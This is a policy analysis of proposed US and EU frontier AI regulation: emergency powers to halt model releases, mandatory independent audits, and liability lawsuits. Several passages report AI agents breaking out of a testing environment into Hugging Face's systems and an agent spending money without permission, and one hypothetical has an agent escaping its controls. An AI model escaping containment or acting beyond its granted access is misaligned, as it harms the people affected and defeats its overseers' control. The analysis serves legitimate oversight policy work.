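This procedure suits a long investigation better than a launch in two days. The AI Office must consult a board of member state representatives before it evaluates a model. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although it can shorten this in an emergency. The act's duties also apply mainly to models already on the EU market, so the Commission would probably have a firmer legal basis after the launch than before it. A company could challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended the decision.

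| | Who must hear of the test result | Who can stop the release | What is needed | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York from 2027 | The public, at release | Nobody, under the act | No such power | No order to challenge |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | DIGIT, within 72 hours | A court, at the attorney general's request | Evidence that persuades the court | In court, then on appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, within 72 hours of an outside assessor finding imminent risk | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department; court review of a final order |
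| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, within 72 hours of a completed outside assessment | A federal judge, at the department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause | In court, then presumably on appeal |
| Cantwell's framework | The independent auditor, before release | The release is barred until the model passes | An audit showing that the model meets federal standards | Not yet specified in a bill |
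| European Union | AI Office, by about release, if the developer signed the code of practice | European Commission | Usually an evaluation showing a serious concern | Response to the Commission, then the EU courts |

Under every American design except Cantwell's, officials might learn of the danger only after the launch, even if the company obeyed every rule. Legislators could fix this with a fairly light requirement that companies report such a result immediately and then wait a few days before releasing the model.

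### The case for acting early

The best reason to act early is that some releases cannot be undone. If a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and no later order will get every copy back. Even if a company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, it cannot take back instructions the model has already given a user.

Developers face a conflict of interest when deciding whether to postpone a launch, because a delay will cost money and may let a competitor get ahead. Many of the people making the decision may be conscientious, but the public has no way to check. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons, for which the government rather than the manufacturer defines the hazard. Under its plan, federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI models,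 and independent examiners would work inside the companies while they made their decisions.

Recent incidents strengthen this case. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports RAISE Act 2.0, told Fox-Sowell that outside researchers investigating the incident had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. A regulator with a right of access would not have needed the company's cooperation.

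The federal government has also restricted models without a law designed for that purpose. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that, according to the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 using export controls, which are rules on sending technology abroad. This suggests that the government will intervene in these decisions even if Congress does nothing. A statute could at least require evidence, reasons, deadlines and an appeal.

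Even under the FRONTIER Act, regulators may intervene too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI models, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If an assessor found in March that a company's safeguards against biological misuse were poor, it would be better for the under secretary to order improvements then than for the secretary to halt a launch in September.

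### Objections to the power to halt

Officials will sometimes halt a safe model, because it is hard to measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and an alarming result may disappear when a second laboratory repeats the test. Businesses and hospitals may lose a useful tool during the halt. The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessors to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the secretary can issue an emergency order based on the risk alone, and the emergency section provides no compensation if the order turns out to be mistaken.

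The bill lets the secretary restrict particular users, purposes or safeguards. In the Thursday case, an order could block access to the model's biological capabilities but still allow its use for programming, if the company could reliably separate the two. The secretary must also withdraw an order once the risk has passed. These limits considerably reduce the harm a mistaken order can do. A wrongful delay of a few weeks is also much easier to repair than an epidemic, so it makes sense to accept some wrongful halts when the feared harm is this large. That reasoning is weaker when a halt lasts many months or the danger is speculative.

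A power to halt could also discourage testing. If a bad result can block a launch, the company has a reason to skip the test or design an easy one. Voluntary testing is therefore a poor basis for this power. A regulator would need to specify which dangers a company must test for, or have outsiders run some of the tests.

Political misuse is probably the most serious worry in the United States. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, and a secretary could halt one company's model because its chief executive had criticised the administration, while letting a friendlier competitor release an equally dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act would require a written basis for each order and a report to Congress within three days. It would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.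 But the administration could claim another purpose for an export restriction. The secretary would also have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company could spend 45 days under an unpublished order, during which a court could hear only its constitutional claims.

An administration might also refuse to use the power when it should. In September 2026, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A secretary who agreed with him might never issue an order. Procedural safeguards for companies would not prevent this, because they all apply after the secretary has decided to act.

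Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. The risk is high in frontier AI because there are few companies to regulate, and many of the people able to assess a model work for one of them or might want to. Biometric Update reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has warned that the largest companies could shape federal AI policy around their own agendas. Having more than one enforcer is a partial remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could halt a model, but state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports the Act requires could sue over the reporting duties even if the under secretary were too timid to act.

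The last objection is that the government lacks the expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the under secretary's duties under the bill, including licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports, writing several sets of rules and advising on emergency orders. The bill creates the post through a definition and has no section on staff or budget. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering large developers, whereas New York's fees cover the cost of administering its whole act. The under secretary would also have just 180 days to complete three sets of rules.

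This is a strong criticism of the bill but a weaker one of regulators in general. An office with enough money could hire its own scientists and use outside experts, as the EU's can. Attorneys general would need the same expertise to prove that a company's tests were inadequate, if enforcement were left to them. Congress has to fund that expertise if it wants officials to stop models on technical grounds.

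### Whether an agency or a judge should decide

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are more alike than their supporters might make them sound. Both would make the Commerce Department responsible for responding to the danger, apply at roughly the same level of harm, send disputes to the federal district court in Washington, and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model on these grounds. They differ mainly in who decides first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary stops the model and a judge may review the decision weeks later. Under Anthropic's draft, the company can keep the model available until a judge orders otherwise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

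The case for letting the agency decide rests more on how each system treats doubtful evidence than on speed. The agency's advantage in speed may be overrated, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and the department's lawyers could ask for one on Wednesday if the final bill allowed it. Suppose one laboratory found that the model gave serious help with a pathogen and another found that it did not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court could overturn the secretary's final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so an order with a reasonable basis would probably survive. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade the judge that the risk was real and imminent, and it might fail because the tests conflicted.

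Judges have no laboratory and usually no technical training, which is a reason not to ask them to settle a dispute like that in a day. But they hold office for life, so they are much harder for a president to pressure. Anthropic has already had to suspend its models once, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge, but its experience is also evidence that the worry about executive power is realistic.

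It would probably be better to let the secretary stop a release immediately, but have the order lapse after a week or two unless a judge found enough evidence to continue it. Officials could then prevent the Thursday launch without first winning a lawsuit, and the company would get an independent hearing much sooner than the FRONTIER Act allows. An emergency can justify acting before a judge has seen the evidence, but it is hard to see why it would justify keeping most challenges out of court for 45 days. A judge's review would not help if the secretary refused to act, so Congress would also need to let someone else, such as the under secretary or a state attorney general, take the evidence to court.

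## The case for mandatory independent audits

Officials in California and New York depend mostly on companies, employees and journalists to tell them about violations. Supporters of mandatory audits want an outsider to examine each large developer every year, whether or not anybody has complained. Of the three states, only Illinois requires this, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two.

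### What an audit can check

"Audit" can mean anything from reading a company's website to testing its models in a laboratory. The developer in the earlier example promises that before it releases each new model, two outside laboratories will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. An auditor could ask four increasingly ambitious questions.

1. Do the documents exist? The auditor checks that the company has published a framework and a transparency report for each model, covering the required topics.
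2. Did the company follow its framework? In a compliance audit, the auditor asks for both laboratories' reports, checks the dates, and compares the results with what the company told the public.
3. Is the framework good enough? An adequacy assessment might conclude that the promised tests miss the most dangerous kinds of help.
4. Is the model safe? The auditor tests the model and its safeguards directly and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

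Auditors can assess whether a company complies with its safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether a particular model is safe. These are separate questions, because a company can comply fully with a useless framework, and a model can be dangerous even if the framework is sensible. Auditors can check compliance mostly from records, but assessing adequacy and safety requires scientific judgements on which experts often disagree.

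Audits also vary in how certain their findings are, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the highest it can rule out any serious deception. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and calls for the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible, so even a compliance audit would currently depend partly on the company's honesty.

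### How the Illinois audit works

Section 10 of Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so there will be little to audit at first, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

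The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements. The audit therefore answers the first two questions on the list but not the last two, because the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A company could hide an incident and still pass, unless it had also committed in its framework to report it.

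The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed rules under that name, but AI safety has no equivalent yet, and the act does not expressly authorize any agency to write one.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. An auditor doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. However, the act doesn't define "financial interest", so an auditor might also be able to sell the company consulting services.

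The company must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. To protect secrets or security, the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The access clause mentions only materials, so an Illinois auditor has no express right to interview the engineer who ran a test or to try the model. The FRONTIER Act repeats much of Illinois's wording for its compliance audit but adds access to "personnel" and "systems".

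The signed report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

The company gets the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but that clause still allows the company's redactions. The act also exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers.

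The act penalises a company for not having an audit, but failing one is not a violation in itself. A bad finding could still lead to a lawsuit, because breaking the framework is a violation. If the auditor discovered that only one laboratory had tested a model, the company would probably have to publish that, since the act does not allow redactions just to avoid embarrassment. The attorney general could then sue over a documented breach. But the auditor has no duty under the act to warn officials, even of an immediate danger, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a careless or dishonest report.

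### Who should approve the auditors

Illinois puts nobody in charge of overseeing the auditors. In May 2026, before his RAISE Act 2.0, Senator Gounardes proposed a bill devoted to audits that would fill that gap in New York. Until 2029, companies could pick any verifier with no financial stake in them, and after that they could pick only verifiers that the state's new AI office, DIGIT, had accredited (New York State Senate, 2026). DIGIT could revoke an accreditation and could make a verifier's staff wait before taking a job with a frontier developer.

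The verifier would have to say where a framework needed more clarity or detail. This would help with vague promises, because an outside expert would give the company a list of the passages that nobody could enforce. The verifier would also check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. Officials could inspect the unredacted report, and the verifier rather than the company would publish the summary.

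The state-licensed examiners in RAISE Act 2.0 would carry out their audits every year, as PYMNTS reports.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment from a federally licensed "independent verification organization". A June draft from the bill's lead sponsors would have applied such licensed audits more widely. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* put the draft's threshold at $500 million in revenue, and IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the audits would have been twice-yearly.

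The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July would require licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to submit their proposed tests and methods for approval.

1. At least every six months, the assessor sends its full report to the under secretary and the company simultaneously.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will correct any weaknesses.
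3. The assessor has seven days to give its opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the under secretary a summary of the findings and that opinion.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must say so within seven days. It can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This would give assessors a good reason to document the problems they find.

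However, no clause expressly requires the company to make the fixes. If it refused, the under secretary could order another assessment, but the commerce secretary could not stop the model until the risk became imminent.

Assessors would also find it hard to weigh benefits against risks, which the bill requires them to do when judging whether safeguards are acceptable. A private firm might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, and that judgement is as much political as technical.

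Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Registration can be much weaker than licensing, because a register may only record who does the work, while a licensing official can reject applicants with poor methods.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, took a more voluntary approach. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits.

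| | Illinois act | New York verification bill | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Illinois | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
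| Who may do the work | A competent firm with no financial interest | From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers | A competent firm with no financial interest | Federally licensed organisations |
| Main question | Did the company follow section 10 and its own framework? | Did it follow its framework, and is the framework clear? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
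| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Officials' access to the full report | No express right | On request | Company must send the under secretary the unredacted text | Sent directly to the under secretary |

### What officials would miss without audits

The developer in the earlier example might use one laboratory instead of two because the second is fully booked. It would release the model on time and disclose in its transparency report only that outside evaluators took part. Perhaps five employees would know about the missing test. Unless one of them spoke up, California's attorney general would have no reason to ask. An auditor would routinely request the second laboratory's report and find that there wasn't one.

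Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for mandatory independent audits. An employee who reports a problem may be risking their career, even with legal protection. And in some failures, nobody knows there is a problem to report, because each team believes another team ran the test.

More disclosure would not fully solve the problem either. Brundage and colleagues argue that many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. A company that published exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves steal them. An auditor can examine the protections in private and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use, much as accountants do with a company's books.

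Some developers already invite outsiders to test their models, but usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it and whether they publish the results. Someone who reads a favourable evaluation cannot tell whether there was also an unfavourable one. A legal duty at least means that the developer cannot choose whether to be audited.

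Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a legal duty to hire auditors. That is a reason to be careful with their more optimistic claims about what audits can achieve, but it does little to weaken the basic argument that officials need a source of information other than the company and its staff.

### Objections to mandatory audits

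Few people can judge the safety of a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that would need auditing. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start date for audits gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If that is too short, companies may hire weak auditors to meet the deadline.

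The shortage matters less for Illinois because its law covers only a few companies, and a compliance audit can combine ordinary auditors, who know how to trace a record, with a few AI specialists. Adequacy assessments need far more of these specialists, so the FRONTIER Act would require them only from a year after the under secretary first licenses an assessor with room for clients. If nobody ever qualified for a licence, the largest developers would never need an assessment. The Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many assessors there are and how independent they are.

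Opponents can also point to the lack of settled standards. Two competent auditors might examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are adequate. This is a serious problem for adequacy assessments but a minor one for compliance audits, which check a company against its own promises. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, sees an advantage in licensing assessors "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Assessors could update their tests as models changed, and they would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete.

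Someone would still have to judge the auditors' methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. This nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Illinois has no such body, so in practice the first few auditors and their clients will set the state's standards.

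An auditor with access to a company's security plans is another target for thieves and foreign governments, so audits do increase the risk of leaks. Companies already take this risk when they share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. Requiring auditors to read documents on site and sign strict confidentiality agreements would reduce the risk, but a developer could also use such rules to obstruct the audit. For example, an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to document a violation. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than SB 315 because its adequacy assessors would accept only reasonable security rules "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and their reports would have to describe any limits on their access.

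The hardest objection to answer is that audits may give false assurance. Customers and officials may take a favourable report to mean that a model is safe, when the auditor has found only that the company kept some undemanding promises. Because companies keep changing their models, an audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They would attach an expiry condition to each finding and require new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Illinois requires only an annual audit, which could easily miss several new models.

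Compliance audits may strengthen developers' incentive to promise very little, so the auditor may certify a framework that commits them to almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would help prevent this. Illinois has no such requirements, so its audit is a good way to catch broken promises but a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

Another concern is that auditors may not report honestly on a client that can replace them. Dishonest auditors would risk losing their accreditation under New York's bill or their licence under the FRONTIER Act, but under both bills the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

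### Whether passing an audit should limit liability

If a certified model helped someone cause an epidemic and the victims' families sued the developer, the certificate would help protect the company under a safe harbour such as SB 813's. Illinois has no such rule, and its act leaves all other legal duties in place. A favourable audit there might be evidence that the company was careful, but it would not block the lawsuit.

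Supporters of a safe harbour say it could persuade companies to volunteer for stricter checks than a legislature could impose. A developer might agree to an intrusive assessment if it could then predict its legal risks, and certifiers could develop better tests than legislators would have written.

This is a reasonable argument for a voluntary scheme, but it mostly stops applying once audits are compulsory, because companies no longer need a reward for having one. If a safe harbour gives certified companies legal protection, they will look for the certifier who grants certificates most easily, and the people the model injures will bear part of the loss from a mistake. The developer will also have less reason to fix a danger it discovers after certification.

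Attaching a safe harbour to a compliance audit would be especially unwise. A company could promise very little, keep its promise, and be shielded from lawsuits over harms that stronger precautions would have prevented. If legislators want to reward a good audit result, that result should at least come from an adequacy assessment, and a court should still be able to hear evidence that the company knew of a danger the assessor missed.

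The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor instead. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury that it caused through wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A business that lost $1 billion because an assessor overlooked an obvious flaw could recover nothing from the assessor. This section of the bill gives developers no similar immunity.

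Some legal protection for assessors is sensible because an assessment firm may be small, and a single catastrophe could produce claims many times larger than everything it owns. Without protection, competent firms might refuse the work, which would worsen the shortage. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers any assessor that held a licence at the time, even a negligent one, which leaves the under secretary's power to revoke the licence as the main penalty for careless work. A cap on damages would address the fear of ruin while still giving assessors a financial reason to be careful.

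## The case for private lawsuits

An audit finding does little good if officials ignore it. Under the state laws, the main penalties depend on an attorney general, who may lack the money for a long case or the will to fight a big local employer. Supporters of private lawsuits want people outside government to be able to sue developers.

### Four kinds of lawsuit

People debating "private lawsuits" often fail to distinguish between the several kinds the phrase covers. Suppose again that a developer promised to have two outside laboratories test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, but used only one. Four kinds of lawsuit could follow.

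- Breach of the safety statute: if the law included a private right of action, people could sue because the company broke its framework, perhaps without showing any injury.
- Negligence or product liability: the victims of an attack that someone planned with the model's help could claim compensation, on the ground that the developer was careless or the model defective.
- Consumer deception: a hospital that paid for the model because of the promise could sue to recover its money.
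- Retaliation: an engineer who lost their job for reporting the missing test could sue their employer.

The state laws restrict only private suits over violations of the statutes themselves. New York and Illinois both bar these suits, Illinois through an amendment, as Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. California's wording is a little weaker. The text of SB 53 archived by AGORA lets only the attorney general seek the civil penalty, but it does not expressly bar others from suing over a violation. California's general unfair competition law lets people who have lost money through an unlawful business practice seek restitution or an injunction, so a lawyer might try to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. A court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to prevent that.

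| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the safety statute | Only the attorney general can seek the penalty | No private right of action | No private right of action |
| Negligence or product liability | Untouched | Untouched, and the developer may argue that someone else was responsible | Untouched |
| Consumer deception | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Retaliation | Allowed, with legal fees | Not in the act; general whistleblower law applies | Allowed, through changes to the state's Whistleblower Act |

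A deception suit is usually worth much less than an injury suit. The hospital might get back its subscription fees, but people who never bought the product would normally have no claim, even if it had endangered them.

### What a whistleblower can win

SB 53 gives its most detailed private remedy to employees. A dismissed engineer has to show that reporting a safety problem probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. The company's standard is much higher, so the engineer should win if the company's explanation is merely plausible.

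The engineer can get help before a trial. A judge must grant suitable temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) also lists damages as a possible remedy.

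These suits matter because SB 53's penalty clause does not mention retaliation, so the attorney general cannot use it against a company that fires the person who reported a violation. The special protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists.

Illinois's SB 315 changed the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have made such rules national, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

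Winning a retaliation case can help safety by making other engineers more likely to speak up and the attorney general more likely to hear of the problem, though it doesn't make the company run a safety test it skipped.

### What injured people can already claim

People injured by AI can sue under laws much older than AI. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a congressional panel that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). A product liability claim instead depends on whether a product was defective or lacked adequate warnings.

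For a long time, it was doubtful whether software counts as a product. *Garcia v. Character.AI* was a case about a teenager's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer go ahead because the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling only let the case continue and did not find the company liable.

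Developers probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, say it is generally accepted that the law does not cover text that a company's own model helps to produce. California's AB 316 also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Latham & Watkins.

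Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for a company. Until higher courts decide this and other open questions, neither victims nor developers can predict the result of a case very well.

### Bills that would make suing easier

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the main question by declaring AI systems to be products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child, in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* sets out four grounds for suing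 a developer:

- a defective design, if a reasonable alternative was feasible
- a failure to warn
- a broken express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product
- strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care

Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, normally within four years. The bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which raises a question of fairness. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. That could matter to businesses. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) describes a major AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

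Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party might be a clinic whose records another company's agent destroyed. The clinic never agreed to the developer's terms and could not have chosen a safer product, so it has a better claim to protection than most customers.

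A narrower Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

New Jersey's bill A5607 covers chatbots, whether or not a frontier developer makes them. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the bill cleared one Assembly committee on October 19 and then went to another. The attorney general could seek $5,000 per violation, and users could sue over certain privacy violations for $5,000 each or their actual losses, whichever was greater. A provider would also be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the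 provider had taken all reasonable care.

The proposal most directly concerned with catastrophe is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its AI model caused, and victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves.

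Congress may soon vote on some of these ideas. After winning both houses in November, Democrats were preparing bills that included company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Bills that would shield developers

Other legislators want to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would protect them from many civil suits if they met disclosure requirements, according to an adapted NBC News story on NBC News Clone. The bill is about AI in medicine, law and finance. Some state bills offer a safe harbour to companies that follow an approved risk management framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

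A liability shield has some merit where a trained professional stands between the model and the victim. A doctor can check a chatbot's suggested dose against the patient's records, and the patient can still sue the doctor. The developer's disclosures help the doctor know when to be suspicious. In an epidemic, no professional stands between the model and the victims, who never read the disclosures and could not have protected themselves if they had. The same shield would leave them to bear the loss.

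### Why supporters want private suits

A private claimant does not need an official's permission to sue. Even if the commerce secretary refused to use the FRONTIER Act's powers, or a state attorney general had other priorities, someone with a large loss and a good lawyer could still go to court. Many injury lawyers take a share of the award instead of charging upfront, so the victim doesn't need to be rich.

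Victims also have information that officials lack. A hospital hit by a cyberattack will investigate at once, and may trace the attack to an AI agent before any regulator has heard of it. Once a lawsuit survives its early stages, the hospital's lawyers can demand the developer's internal emails and question its engineers under oath, which could uncover evidence that the attorney general never saw.

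Damages also grow with the harm. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals $2 billion because its developer had skipped a promised test, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, which would go to the state, while the hospitals could claim the whole $2 billion. The risk of owing that much gives a company a reason to look for dangers before release. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents this incentive as the main attraction of liability. Legislators also don't have to know in advance which tests a company should run, since a court can ask afterwards what a careful company would have done.

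The argument for private lawsuits is convincing for harms, large or small, that a developer can afford to compensate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly spent somebody's money without permission. No state's frontier law would cover that, but an ordinary lawsuit might. The argument is less convincing when a developer has skipped a test but nobody has been hurt yet, because there is no victim to bring a lawsuit and no outsider knows about the missing test unless an employee speaks up.

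### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Frontier AI laws exist mainly because of disasters larger than any company could pay for, and liability gives companies much less incentive to prevent those. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and its next release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

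Suppose that better safeguards would remove the risk at a cost of $3 billion. Society would benefit overall, because the safeguards would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. But the company would save itself only $1 billion, so it would refuse to add them if it cared only about its shareholders.

Steven Shavell's economics paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how much a company spends on precautions when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. "Judgment proof" is the legal term for a defendant who cannot pay a court's award. In simplified form, a company that spends *x* on precautions faces an accident with probability *p(x)*, and it minimises its total cost, *x + p(x) × L*, where *L* is what it would have to pay. If the accident would do $1 trillion of harm but the company can pay only $100 billion, *L* is $100 billion. The company stops spending when another dollar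 of precaution would save it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still save the public almost ten.

Liability also gives the company no reason to make a disaster smaller once the damage exceeds its assets, because shareholders lose everything whether the harm is $200 billion or $1 trillion. Strict liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, does not fix this, because it makes cases easier to win but does not give the company more money to pay damages. Making several developers liable together helps only if the others can pay. A severe enough disaster might also leave no working courts.

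Compulsory insurance is a partial answer, though no ordinary insurer could cover a $1 trillion claim. The panel that Keith covered discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share some of the cost of a serious accident at any plant. An insurer can charge a careless developer more and insist on inspections, so the developer would pay something for its risks before anything went wrong. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* favours insurance on balance but lists gaps in it, including companies that cannot pay and shocks that cause many losses at once.

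### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. Courts normally award punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish and deter, for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that courts should also award them when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a catastrophe, even without malice.

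In the same example, the company would never pay for $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose the release also has a 30% chance of causing a near miss instead of a catastrophe, such as an agent that escapes its controls and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. If the court then added $30 billion in punitive damages, the expected punitive payment would be 30% of that, or $9 billion, which equals the harm the company would otherwise not pay for. The company could afford those damages, and it would now have a reason to buy the $3 billion safeguards.

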